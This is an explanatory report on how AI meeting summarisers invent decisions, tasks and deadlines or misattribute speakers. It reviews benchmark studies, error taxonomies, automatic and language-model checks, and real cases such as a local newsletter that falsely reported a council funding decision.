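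One remedy is to separate finding the facts from writing the prose. In *Re-FRAME*, GPT-4o first extracts single facts with the context needed to understand them, then rates their importance, arranges them in an outline, and writes the summary from those facts alone. A language model rated the severity of hallucinations on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher is worse, and the rating fell from 3 to 1 on one set of meetings and from 4 to 1 on another. But the prompt for the first step includes an instruction to discard hedged statements, such as "Maybe we should...". This prevents GPT-4o from recording Eilidh's suggestion about the launch as a decision, but it also leaves the suggestion out entirely, although minutes need to include open points.

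A model can also get names wrong when the transcript is correct. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists errors that recent models made when summarising a research paper. Gemini wrote "FactCheck" for a method called "FaStFact", and a GPT model reversed a finding. The first error resembles a recogniser writing "Harvest" for "Tarvos", except that the correct spelling was in the model's input.

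### Three errors that matter in minutes

The following dialogues are constructed. In each, the transcript is correct.

In the first example, the minutes turn a proposal into a decision. Omar says, "We could drop the printed manual and just put it online." Eilidh answers, "Right, that would save a bit," and Omar continues, "Anyway, the packaging." The minutes read, "Decision: Drop the printed manual and publish it online." But "right" often means only that somebody is listening, and the group changed the subject without settling anything. The manual belongs under the points that need further discussion.

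In another meeting, the minutes assign a task to the wrong person. Ruth, the chair, looks at Omar and says, "Can you send the supplier the drawings?" Omar nods. Eilidh adds, "They'll want them as PDFs." The minutes read, "Eilidh to send the supplier the drawings as PDFs." The transcript doesn't include the glance or the nod. Eilidh speaks next and knows something about the task, so her name is a reasonable guess.

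A model can invent a deadline by combining two things that people did say. Eilidh says, "I'll look at the battery figures again." Ruth replies, "Good. I'm seeing the client on Friday, by the way." The minutes read, "Eilidh to check the battery figures by Friday." Nobody set that deadline, though it might be a sensible one, and Eilidh may miss it if she doesn't read the minutes.

### Who is "you"?

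Recognising Omar's lost task requires working out whom Ruth meant by "you". *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell whom a speaker is addressing, using 4,051 utterances from ten four-person AMI meetings. For each utterance, a model had to choose a specific participant, the group, or nobody in particular. Every model received the correct transcript up to that point, with speakers identified, and some also received sound and video.

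Always answering "the group" would have been right 47.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 55.7% of the time using sound and video, and Qwen3-14B was right 52.3% of the time using only text. A simple, older type of classifier trained on meetings of this kind did about as well as Gemini, at 56.4%.

The researchers also asked twelve people to watch parts of two meetings and judge whom each of 347 utterances addressed. The viewers were right 66.6% of the time and Gemini 61.4%. More of these utterances addressed a single person, so always answering "the group" would have scored only 28.4%. The viewers were not native speakers of English and answered by intuition, so the meeting participants themselves would probably do better.

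Gemini's accuracy depended mostly on the words. It fell from 61.4% to 38.3% without the earlier conversation, but only to 59.6% without sound and video. When the researchers added a text description of where the speaker was looking, accuracy rose to 64.1%, although the same information was already in the video. Adding a camera to the meeting room would therefore do little to improve the minutes unless the software can track where people are looking.

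This test was harder than writing minutes in one respect, because neither the models nor the viewers could see what came next. A summariser has the complete transcript, where a reply such as "Sure, I'll do it" often settles the question. But some cases may have no clear answer, since the trained annotators who labelled the AMI meetings could use the whole conversation and still agreed only moderately. The experiment did not test "we", which is also ambiguous, since "we should call the client" can commit the speaker, the whole team or nobody.

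### Sorting the errors

A common distinction, from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues in 2020, is between intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that is not in it. If the transcript gives the date as 9 March and never mentions approval, writing "9 May" in the summary is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding "the client has approved the date" is an extrinsic one.

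Researchers who study meeting summaries have since divided errors into finer categories. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) defined nine error types and had annotators mark them in 200 summaries of meetings from the QMSum collection. They named the resulting dataset QMSum Mistake.

| Error type | What is wrong | Share of summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total omission | An important topic or point is missing | 81% |
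| Partial omission | The topic is there but lacks important detail | 79% |
| Hallucination | The summary misrepresents the meeting or adds to it | 62% |
| Irrelevance | It includes side matters | 51% |
| Redundancy | It repeats itself | 48.5% |
| Structure | Events or arguments are in the wrong order | 47% |
| Language | Wording is wrong or ambiguous | 43% |
| Incoherence | Sentences do not follow from one another | 39% |
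| Coreference | A statement or reference goes to the wrong person or thing | 19% |

These shares come from a collection built to study errors, so they should not be used to judge the software of 2026. The researchers used summaries from GPT-3.5, Phi-3 and several older models, some of which they chose because they make severe mistakes, and included 31 error-free summaries as a control. The omissions are also unsurprising, since the models had at most 200 tokens to cover meetings that averaged about 9,000 words.

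DIAL-SUMMER divides the errors differently, into five types that concern whole turns and speakers and five that concern what somebody said within a turn. The examples in the table are invented. Suppose that Eilidh says, "The new sensor costs nine euros. I think the old one failed in the cold," and Omar then asks, "Should we order fifty?"

| Error type | Level | Example in the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
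| Wrong turn sequence | Turn | Omar asked about an order, and then Eilidh gave the price. |
| Missed turn | Turn | (Omar's question is missing.) |
| Speaker misattribution | Turn | Omar gave the price of the new sensor. |
| Speaker identity bias | Turn | Omar, an older colleague, asked about an order. |
| Viewpoint distortion | Turn | The old sensor failed in the cold. |
| Wrong linking | Within a turn | Eilidh said that the old sensor costs nine euros. |
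| Changed meaning | Within a turn | Omar said that the team should order fifty. |
| Extrinsic conversation | Within a turn | Eilidh offered to ask for a discount. |
| Extrinsic context | Within a turn | Omar asked about an order, probably because stock is low. |
| Missed conversation | Within a turn | Eilidh gave the price of the new sensor. (The amount is missing.) |

Viewpoint distortion is a useful category for minutes because a rule covering only invented content would miss it. Eilidh did say that the old sensor failed, but she was not sure, and the summary presents her opinion as fact. Ramnath and colleagues do not count viewpoint distortion as hallucination because it is harmless in many everyday summaries.

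Annotators applied the ten types to 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. Errors within a turn appeared in 62% of the summaries, and errors about turns or speakers in 24%. Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8%. Most types of error affected only one sentence, so a summary with a hallucination could still be mostly right. The chats had only two speakers and at most 20 turns, and a model summarizing a meeting has many more chances to mix people up.

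### How often do newer models invent things about meetings?

Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft tested three newer OpenAI models on 20 transcripts from QMSum. They asked each model roughly 3,400 questions like those a participant might have. Another model compared each answer with the transcript and graded it from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. An answer failed if either grade was 3 or lower.

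GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. These rates overstate how often an ordinary question goes wrong, because the software that wrote the questions gradually learned which kinds cause failures. In a comparison on five of the transcripts, 7.1% of answers failed with this method, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random.

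The table shows the number of failures of each kind, worked out from the published percentages.

| Failure | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague words made definite | 52 | 86 | 148 |
| Unsupported count or "complete" list | 36 | 75 | 66 |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 19 | 47 | 102 |
| Discussion reported as a decision | 15 | 61 | 65 |
| Invented task, owner or due date | 28 | 29 | 52 |
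| Wrong order of events | 15 | 29 | 46 |
| Wrong motive | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| Unsupported list of participants | 7 | 8 | 20 |

The errors in the three constructed dialogues all fall into the third, fourth and fifth rows, which together account for 40% of the failures. The newest model did much better on two of these rows. It reported a discussion as a decision 15 times, compared with 61 for GPT-4.1, and gave a statement to the wrong speaker 19 times, compared with 47. But it invented tasks, owners or due dates almost exactly as often as GPT-4.1 did. The numbers are small, and the study does not explain the difference, but such inventions are among the most harmful errors in minutes.

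Informal meetings were harder than formal ones for all three models. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of the questions about product design meetings, 5.8% of those about research meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people speak in turn and at length. An ordinary project meeting is more like a design or research meeting than a parliamentary session.

### Do summaries leave out more than they invent?

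A failed answer affects one question, but a summary makes dozens of claims. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) counted both kinds of error in summaries of 114 meetings: 58 White House press briefings, 34 city council meetings and 22 internal company meetings. All three work at Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting software.

For each meeting, two language models each listed the points and decisions that a summary should contain, and software merged the lists into one reference. Two models then checked every claim in a summary against the reference, and every point in the reference against the summary. The table gives the averages per summary.

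| Model | Claims | Claims judged wrong | Points in the reference | Points left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.2 | 12.1 | 26.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3 | 16.1 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 26.4 | 1.2 |

GPT-5.1 left out far fewer points than GPT-4.1-mini, but its summaries contained 50% more wrong claims, mainly because it wrote more. The share of claims judged wrong was nearly the same for all three models, between 43% and 45%, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

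The claims judged wrong, over 40% of the total, may include true ones, because the judges compared the summaries with the reference, not the transcript, and counted any detail missing from the reference as wrong. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), another study of meeting minutes, annotators decide first whether the transcript supports a fact and separately whether the human minute-taker thought it worth recording. For example, "The meeting lasted two hours" can be true and still not belong in the minutes.

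The press briefings were affected most by this. Only 42 to 47% of the claims about them passed, which the Cisco researchers attribute largely to references that were too coarse for such dense material. For the company meetings, where people had corrected the references, 70 to 72% passed. GPT-5.1's summaries of the company meetings scored 0.976 out of 1 when a different model graded each summary as a whole against the same references instead of checking each claim. That method is likely to miss a single wrong name or date, so the true share of false claims probably lies between the two methods' estimates.

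About 91% of the errors the judges labelled were additions that the reference did not support. Only 2.5% contradicted the reference or changed how certain something was. Dropping a "maybe" is much rarer than adding a detail, but it can do more damage, because added details are often true or harmless.

Whether omission or invention is more common depends largely on how long the summary is and what counts as an omission. In QMSum Mistake, which had a 200-token limit, more summaries had a total omission than a hallucination. In DIAL-SUMMER, 70.3% of the summaries had a hallucination, compared with 29.7% that skipped a whole turn and 73.4% that lacked some detail. GPT-5.1's long summaries left out fewer than one point in twenty.

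A user who asks for fuller minutes will therefore probably get fewer missing tasks but more doubtful lines. An invented task is also easier to notice than an omitted one, because it appears in the minutes under somebody's name and that person may object to it.

### What has improved

Zhong and colleagues later ran the same test on the council and company meetings with a newer model, GPT-5.4. It included 87.5% of the reference points, compared with 79.4% for GPT-4.1. On the company meetings alone, the figures were 92.0% and 81.6%. The share of claims judged accurate rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%. By this measure, the newer model is much better at including what matters but only slightly better at leaving out claims the reference doesn't support.

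The Microsoft results look more encouraging because the failure rate halved between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2-chat. They are also better evidence about invention, because the judge compared the answers with the transcript itself. But a model answering one question can rely on a few passages, while a summariser has to get the whole meeting right. GPT-5.2 also both wrote the questions and graded the answers. Neither study covers the models that vendors have released since.

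Larger models and more detailed instructions may not prevent invented content. *MeetMulti-X* (2025) compared 23 models on writing minutes and found that those with fewer than eight billion parameters performed almost as well as much larger ones. Longer prompts consistently made the output worse, so a long list of warnings against invented deadlines may not help. The best results came with about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens of context, so giving a model room for more text did not always improve the minutes.

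Khairy and colleagues tested five models, three from OpenAI plus DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, on the 1,047 questions that at least one of the OpenAI models had already failed. All five failed on 124 of them. The researchers attribute these failures to the transcripts rather than to any one model. This fits with how often people in meetings leave it unclear what they have agreed.

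## Can software find the errors before anyone reads the minutes?

Software can find some of the errors. It easily detects minutes that belong to a different meeting, but it often misses a changed meaning or a statement attributed to the wrong person. Most checks also compare the minutes with the transcript, so they miss names that the speech recogniser got wrong.

Researchers designed many of these checks to compare summarisers, which is easier than screening the minutes of a single meeting. A score that misjudges many individual summaries can still show which of two programs is better on average, but someone about to send out minutes needs to know which line is wrong.

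### Counting matching words

The oldest checks compare a summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share. If the summary has a words, the reference has b words and m of them match, then m/a is the share of the summary that matches and m/b is the share of the reference that matches. The usual score combines the two:

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (a + b)

Other versions count shared pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) or find the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts (ROUGE-L).

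To see the weakness, suppose the reference is the 13-word sentence "Eilidh may move the Tarvos launch to 9 March if the supplier agrees".

| Line in the summary | Words | Matches | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hayley will move the Harvest launch to 9 March | 9 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Eilidh could reschedule Tarvos for 9 March, pending supplier approval | 10 | 5 | 0.43 |

The false line scores higher because it reuses more of the wording. BERTScore handles paraphrase better because it represents each token as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context, then pairs it with the most similar token in the other text. This lets "reschedule" match "move". But two first names in the same position also have similar numbers, so BERTScore probably treats "Hayley" as a near match for "Eilidh". Both scores need a reference summary, which an ordinary meeting doesn't have.

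In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein and colleagues tested how such scores respond to errors that annotators had marked in 35 summaries by LED, a model from 2020. ROUGE-1 tended to be lower when information was missing (a correlation of −0.40), but it had almost no relation to hallucinations (0.05) or to statements attributed to the wrong person (−0.07). BLEU, which counts how many of the summary's phrases occur in the reference, rose as hallucinations became more severe (0.35). So did QuestEval (0.34), which turns one text into questions and looks for the answers in the other. Its questions may not have been exacting enough to expose invented details. In about a third of the combinations of score and error type, the score either did not respond to the error or rose with it.

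These figures come from only a few summaries by one old model, so they are mainly of historical interest. Kirstein and colleagues suggested using language models as judges instead, and many researchers now do.

### Do language-model judges agree with people?

A language-model judge reads the transcript and the minutes and gives marks, so it needs no reference. The organisers of AutoMin, the contest for software that writes minutes, tried this in 2023. As Ghosal, Bojar and colleagues (2023) report in *Overview of the Second Shared Task on Automatic Minuting (AutoMin)*, people marked the minutes from 1 to 5 for adequacy (whether they capture the main topics), relevance, fluency and grammar. GPT-4 marked the same qualities. The organisers then took each pair of systems and checked whether GPT-4 had put the same one ahead as the people had:

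pairwise accuracy = pairs ordered the same way / all pairs

The organisers put GPT-4's accuracy at 50 to 66%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. ROUGE-1 did much better on adequacy, with 85.7%, or 18 of the 21 pairs. The organisers suggest that a summary seldom shares important keywords with the reference, but that a match is a reliable sign of adequacy when it occurs. This doesn't contradict the invented example, because keyword matches averaged over many meetings can show which system covers the topics better without showing which line is false.

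With 21 pairs, a single pair changes the result by 4.8 percentage points. GPT-4 also agreed with people more often when the organisers used people's marks for single items in the minutes instead of whole documents, reaching 81% or 86% of the pairs on adequacy, depending on the prompt. But it gave nearly the same marks for every quality it was supposed to judge separately, and it gave higher marks to minutes by GPT models. People liked those too, and marked GPT-4's minutes of English project meetings higher for adequacy (4.58) than the human-written ones (3.97).

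The human annotators also made mistakes. In one meeting, two people discussed their computer science courses and the possibility of failing. A system wrote that both had failed, and the annotators accepted it. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that fluent writing makes such errors easier to miss.

In 2025 the organisers had no money to pay people to mark the minutes, so they relied on GPT-4 with a more careful prompt. Shinde and colleagues had it list the pieces of information in the minutes and link each to evidence in the transcript before giving marks. They tested the prompt on the 2023 minutes and compared GPT-4's marks with the human ones, meeting by meeting. The correlation was 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13 for relevance, so GPT-4's marks were a poor guide to human judgement. ROUGE-1 reached a correlation of about 0.3.

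BARTScore, which uses a language model to measure how probable one text is given another, did best, at about 0.5. But when the organisers recalculated its 2023 scores for minutes of European Parliament sessions, the new scores had a correlation of −0.69 with the old ones, so systems that had scored well now tended to score badly.

The organisers found that 45 of 91 sets of GPT-4's parliamentary minutes had been attached to the wrong meeting by mistake, and these scored much lower on almost every measure. Checking the scores could therefore prevent such mix-ups, but a false line in otherwise correct minutes changes the text far less and may be harder to detect.

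None of these results show whether a judge would notice a wrong name. The project meetings, from the ELITR corpus, have codes in place of names, and people had corrected the transcripts. The parliamentary sessions keep real names, but people marked only 36 sets of minutes from them, and the official minutes mostly record formalities such as votes.

The only outside team to submit minutes in 2025 had trained its summariser with a reward for names that match the source. But a summary can avoid wrong names by saying very little, and this team's summaries of project meetings averaged at most about 80 words. GPT-4 gave them roughly 1 out of 5 for adequacy.

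### Which errors does a judge notice?

An overall mark hides which errors a judge can detect. Ramnath and colleagues tested this with the error types described earlier, on the 192 summaries that people had annotated. They gave each judge the definition of one error and some examples, and asked whether each sentence of a summary contained it. The table shows the results for whole summaries as balanced accuracy:

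balanced accuracy = (share of faulty summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed) / 2

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% |
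| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Both judges did little better than chance at detecting changed meaning, such as a question turned into a statement. This matters in minutes, where reporting a question as a decision is one of the worst errors. The researchers think the models may be less likely than the annotators to count changes in meaning as errors.

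Results for speaker misattribution were better, but still too weak for unattended use. If a judge with a balanced accuracy of 71% made both kinds of mistake equally often, it would miss 29% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flag 29% of the sound ones. The two judges also had different strengths, with GPT-5 much better at detecting when a summary presents somebody's opinion as fact.

The test used short chats between one person and an AI assistant, so a judge had much less text to search than in a meeting transcript. But both models have since been replaced, and the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was close to chance on most error types, which suggests that more capable models will do better.

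A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a language model judged summaries against a checklist, including whether they contradicted anything in the conversation. One round of edits closed loopholes that had let doubtful summaries through, but it also reduced the pass rate for sound summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%. An office that tightened its own checklist in this way could get warnings on nearly half of its good minutes.

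### Checking one fact at a time

An entailment check tests whether one text supports another. For example, given "Ruth will call the client tomorrow", a program should accept "Ruth plans to call the client" and reject "Ruth has called the client". These programs are smaller and cheaper than chatbots, and they check each statement separately, so a reader can see which one failed.

In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of check with a language model. To measure faithfulness, GPT-4o first breaks the summary into single facts. DeBERTa-v3, an entailment model, then compares each fact with the conversation, five lines at a time. A fact counts as supported if the score for any group of lines is above a threshold.

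For coverage, the process runs the other way. GPT-4o picks the 20 most important facts in the conversation, and the entailment model looks for each of them in the summary. Because GPT-4o's choice varies, it makes the selection five times and the software pools the lists. The two scores are

faithfulness = supported summary facts / all summary facts

coverage = conversation facts found in the summary / conversation facts selected

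The researchers used the method to measure how much speech recognition and translation harm summaries. They took telephone calls in four languages, transcribed them with Whisper, machine-translated the transcripts into English, and had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries. They scored the summaries against correct translations. In the table, "clean" means GPT-4o worked from the correct translation, and "with errors" means it worked from the machine translation.

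| Language | Word error rate | Faithfulness: clean | With errors | Coverage: clean | With errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 49.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| Mandarin | 34.1% | 96.9% | 93.3% | 40.2% | 35.0% |
| Russian | 34.3% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 50.4% | 36.8% |
| Spanish | 22.9% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 40.3% | 28.4% |

Faithfulness stayed above 90% throughout, but coverage fell by 13 to 40% in relative terms. Those are Sung and colleagues' own figures, although they write that coverage was nearly cut in half. More than half of each fall occurred with machine translation alone, so coverage should fall less when an English meeting is summarised in English.

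GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries when given a garbled transcript. For one Spanish call, it replaced a list of specific topics with "various personal and familial updates", which is too general to be easily wrong. It also changed some details. Ernesto had bought a car and was learning to drive, but GPT-4o wrote that he was only planning to buy one.

Vague summaries can also leave out names. In a Mandarin call, a speaker's daughter Helen had been chosen as a baby model. GPT-4o wrote only that "a child" had been selected, while the smaller Mistral 7B called her "Helena". A check of faithfulness alone would rate GPT-4o's version higher, but minutes are not much use if they assign a task to "a colleague" without naming the person.

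The high faithfulness scores are also partly due to a lenient check. Sung and colleagues tested the entailment model on a public collection of statements about telephone conversations. People had labelled each statement as supported or unsupported. The table shows how often the model was right when it searched the full conversation.

| Threshold | Supported statements recognised | Unsupported statements recognised |
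| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 92.2% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 89.7% | 49.9% |
| 0.98 | 85.0% | 61.4% |

They chose 0.90 because they considered recognising true statements more important. At that setting, three out of five unsupported statements passed. When the model saw only the relevant passage, it recognised 63.6% of the unsupported statements. A full conversation contains many more passages that might seem to support a false statement.

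Suppose that a summary makes 30 statements and three are false. At these rates, the check would pass about 25 of the 27 true statements and two of the three false ones, giving a faithfulness score of 89%. Most of the statements it flagged would be true. If six statements were false, the score would fall only to 86%, even though the number of false statements had doubled.

The real rates for minutes may differ, since some labels in the collection were doubtful and its annotators were unanimous on only half of the statements. But the kind of mistake is a concern, because most of the unsupported statements that passed had the wrong tense or the wrong person. In one, speaker A says that "he" plays on the television series Murphy Brown, but according to the statement, A does. A check that makes the same mistake could accept minutes that assign Omar's task to Eilidh.

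Twelve people also ranked summaries written by four language models. Their accuracy rankings agreed only weakly with the faithfulness score, at 0.259 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their informativeness rankings agreed better with the coverage score, at 0.475. The people agreed with one another on only 60% of the pairs of summaries.

Like the AutoMin scores, the method detects a complete failure. When the researchers scored gibberish from a damaged version of Mistral, faithfulness fell from 94% to 36% and coverage fell to zero, while SummaC, an older entailment score, fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. But a faithfulness score of 36% means that more than a third of the "facts" in the gibberish still counted as supported.

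### Can software repair what it finds?

If software can identify an error, it can try to correct it. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein and colleagues divided this work among several copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Each copy received a definition and two examples of one of their nine error types, looked for that type of error, and explained its reasoning. Another copy then used these explanations to rewrite the summary.

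Dividing the work helped. A copy that looked for all nine types at once and explained its reasoning was right about hallucinations in 59% of summaries, worse than the 62% from always answering "yes". A copy that looked only for hallucinations was right in 72%. Accuracy in detecting statements that refer to the wrong person or thing was 91.5%, but only 19% of the summaries had this error, so always answering "no" would have scored 81%. The published figures average about 87% over the nine types, slightly below the researchers' figure of 89%.

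Rewriting improved the average rank of the summaries from 6.75 to 3.75, where lower is better. Human-written summaries averaged 4.04, and summaries that GPT-4 wrote from scratch averaged 4.84. The best version came from a rewriter that saw the explanations but not the transcript. When the rewriter also had the transcript, the average rank worsened to 4.74, partly because the rewritten summaries were repetitive.

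A rewriter without the transcript cannot detect a wrong explanation. If the hallucination detector wrongly flags a real decision, the rewriter may delete it. GPT-4 did most of the ranking, although its judgements agreed well with people's on a sample. The original summaries also contained many errors, which left plenty to improve.

FRAME, the method from *Re-FRAME* that extracts facts before writing, is meant to prevent errors instead, but it also includes two checks. After GPT-4o extracts the facts, a judge compares them with the transcript, removes unsupported ones and adds important missing ones. A reviewer then gives the finished summary error points for departures from the outline, inaccuracy, missing information and formatting problems. Too many points trigger a revision.

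The checks contributed little to FRAME's improvement. Kirstein and colleagues found that only 8 of 150 extracted facts needed revision, and removing the first check made no measurable difference with GPT-4o. Removing the final revision only made the summaries slightly less coherent. But when the researchers merged the extraction and rating of facts into one step, the hallucination rating rose to 5, the worst possible. So most of the benefit seems to come from working in small steps, with the checks serving as a safeguard for weaker models.

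It is hard to say how much better FRAME's summaries are, because the two measures disagree. GPT-4o gave them better hallucination ratings, but it had also written them. Their ROUGE-1 scores fell from 37.7 to 22.9 on one set of meetings and from 39.7 to 20.1 on the other. FRAME arranges a summary by theme rather than in the order of the meeting, which may explain part of the fall.

The same paper introduces P-MESA, a system that uses a profile of a reader's role, knowledge and goals to evaluate summaries written for that reader. For each of seven qualities, including factuality and relevance, it looks for possible errors, rates how serious each one is, and combines the ratings into a score. On 48 summaries that six people had also marked, it missed 7.2% of the summaries with factual problems and wrongly flagged 9.4% of those without, a balanced accuracy of 91.7%.

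This is far better than the 67 to 68% that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when they looked for hallucinations of any kind in the chat summaries. Differences between the summaries probably explain much of the gap. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made serious factual errors in the personalised summaries, whereas most errors in the chat summaries affected a single sentence. P-MESA's result shows that a judge can recognise a summary with serious problems, so a manager might use one to decide which minutes to check first.

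### When the transcript is wrong too

Researchers usually give these checks a correct transcript. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), for example, a Gemma 4 model split medical notes into single claims and compared each claim with a correct transcript. Only 0.08% of the claims in the best system's notes had no support. An office, however, has only the speech recogniser's transcript to check against.

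In the constructed example, the recogniser turned "Eilidh" and "Tarvos" into "Hayley" and "Harvest", and the summariser turned a suggestion into a decision. A perfect check of the summary against the transcript would flag the word "Decision" and the missing condition, but it would accept "Hayley" and "Harvest" because both are in the transcript. If the summariser had written "Eilidh", the check would flag the correct name as unsupported.

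A more capable judge would not solve this. Suppose somebody says "Eilidh" in one meeting and "Hayley" in another, and the recogniser writes "Hayley" both times. If the transcripts and minutes are otherwise identical, a judge that reads only those must give both meetings the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong. The same applies when "nineteenth" becomes "ninth", or when a sentence appears under the wrong speaker. The judge could even treat an "okay" that the recogniser invented as evidence.

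Using several AI judges doesn't help if they all read the same transcript. Checking names against a staff list can catch a name that nobody at the company has, but not a real colleague's name in the wrong place. To catch that mistake, the software has to check the audio.

### Using the recording

The speech recogniser calculates a probability for every token, so software can mark the words with low probabilities. This should catch some names that the recogniser spells differently each time. The software must also pass these marks to the language model, because a model that receives only plain text will present doubtful names as if they were certain.

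But a recogniser can give a wrong word a high confidence score. In the invented calculation where "Harvest" beat "Tarvos" by 500 to one, "Harvest" would score 500/501, or 99.8%, if those were the only candidates. Confidence scores are therefore least useful for finding errors in which a familiar word replaces a rare name.

Running a second recogniser and comparing its transcript with the first can reveal some of these errors. Suppose that each recogniser gets one name in five wrong and that their errors are independent. Both would then be wrong on 4% of names (0.2 × 0.2), and exactly one would be wrong on 32%. The comparison would expose most of the errors, but somebody would have to check about a third of the names to find out which version is right.

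Two recognisers are unlikely to make independent errors. A project name missing from one recogniser's training data is probably missing from the other's as well, and some recognisers were trained on transcripts that Whisper produced. Comparing their transcripts may still trigger a warning if they get a name wrong in different ways, but not if both write the same wrong name, such as "Hayley".

If the software keeps the time of each word, it can link every line of the minutes to the passage of the recording it came from. The link makes checking a doubtful line much quicker than searching through an hour of audio, though it doesn't detect errors itself. A colleague who knows both Eilidh and Hayley can often listen to the passage and settle the name in a few seconds. A line for which the software finds no matching passage is suspect. Links don't help find omissions, because a missing task has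 no line in the minutes, and they are impossible if the organisation keeps no recording.

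## What has happened where automatic notes served as records?

An automatic newsletter has reported funding decisions that a city council never made, and in tests, automatic medical note-takers have recorded drugs that the doctor did not prescribe. Such mistakes do more harm in a record than in a casual summary, because people who were not in the room act on the record. The best evidence comes from medicine and social work, where outsiders have examined how people buy and use the software. Companies seldom publish their minutes, so errors in them rarely become public.

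### How one wrong line spreads

Two of the earlier constructed examples show what can follow from one wrong line in the minutes. In one, Ruth asked Omar to send the supplier the drawings, but the minutes gave the task to Eilidh. In the other, the minutes reported a decision to drop the printed manual, although the group had not decided anything. The sequel in the table, also constructed, adds Jonas, who orders the printing and missed the meeting.

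| When | The drawings | The printed manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same afternoon | Omar sees Eilidh's name beside the task and assumes that she offered to do it. | Jonas reads that the team has dropped the manual. |
| Next day | A task program adds the drawings to Eilidh's list, but she is on leave. | Jonas cancels the printing. |
| A week later | The supplier, still without drawings, starts on another customer's order. | The agenda for the next meeting has an item on the online manual and none on whether to print one. |
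| A month later | Ruth remembers asking somebody, but not whom. | A new colleague asks an AI assistant about the manual. It searches the old minutes and answers that the team decided to drop it. |

Eilidh has the best chance of stopping the first error, because her name is on it. If she had read the notes in time, she would have asked why she was named. Omar could also have objected, but few people question a note that assigns their work to somebody else. The false decision names nobody, and Jonas, whose work it affects most, has no way of knowing it is false.

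Once the minutes wrongly record a question as settled, it drops off the next agenda, and the group loses the discussion in which it would have noticed the mistake. The minutes, the agenda and the assistant's answer then all indicate that the team dropped the manual. The new colleague might take this as confirmation, even though all three trace back to the same false line.

Automatic notes also leave little time for corrections. According to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an AI notetaker can deliver a recap and a to-do list for all the participants seconds after an hour-long video meeting. Anyone who corrects the notes later has to reach people who may already have acted on them.

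Automatic notes can also go to people who should not receive them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a data breach at a hospital in September 2024. An unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' personal information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The notes may well have been accurate, but any errors would have reached the same people.

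People who attended a meeting may be unable to correct its record from memory, because memories fade and reading the text may change what they remember. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who used two short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. They asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. After reading a summary with an error, people tended to remember the clip in a way that matched the error.

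People may remember a discussion they took part in better than a road accident they watched on video. But there is much more to forget in an hour of talk than in a 25-second clip, and people may not read the notes until days later.

### A funding decision that never happened

Civic Sunlight, a start-up in Maine, uses language models to turn council meetings into free newsletters, originally without human editing. In November 2024, its edition for the city of Concord in New Hampshire reported that councillors had agreed to fund both a sports ground called Memorial Field and the Penacook Library Activity Center. CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) explains that the council had only discussed the field, and that the activity centre had received its funding years before.

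The newsletter thus reported one discussion as a decision and an old decision as a new one. Neither claim looked odd, since councils routinely approve funding. A misheard name was easier to spot. The software turned Megunticook Lake into "Megunticock Lake", which greatly amused the newsletter's readers.

One of the founders puts the model's accuracy at 90 to 95%. If that is the share of statements that are correct, a newsletter with 20 statements would typically contain one or two false ones.

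The newsletter was not the council's official record, so the false approval had no legal force, but it could still make work for the city's staff. An opinion piece, the Concord Monitor's *AI in local news*, estimates that each resident who believes such a claim and calls, writes or visits to complain takes up about 20 minutes of staff time. The estimate does not show how many people in Concord complained.

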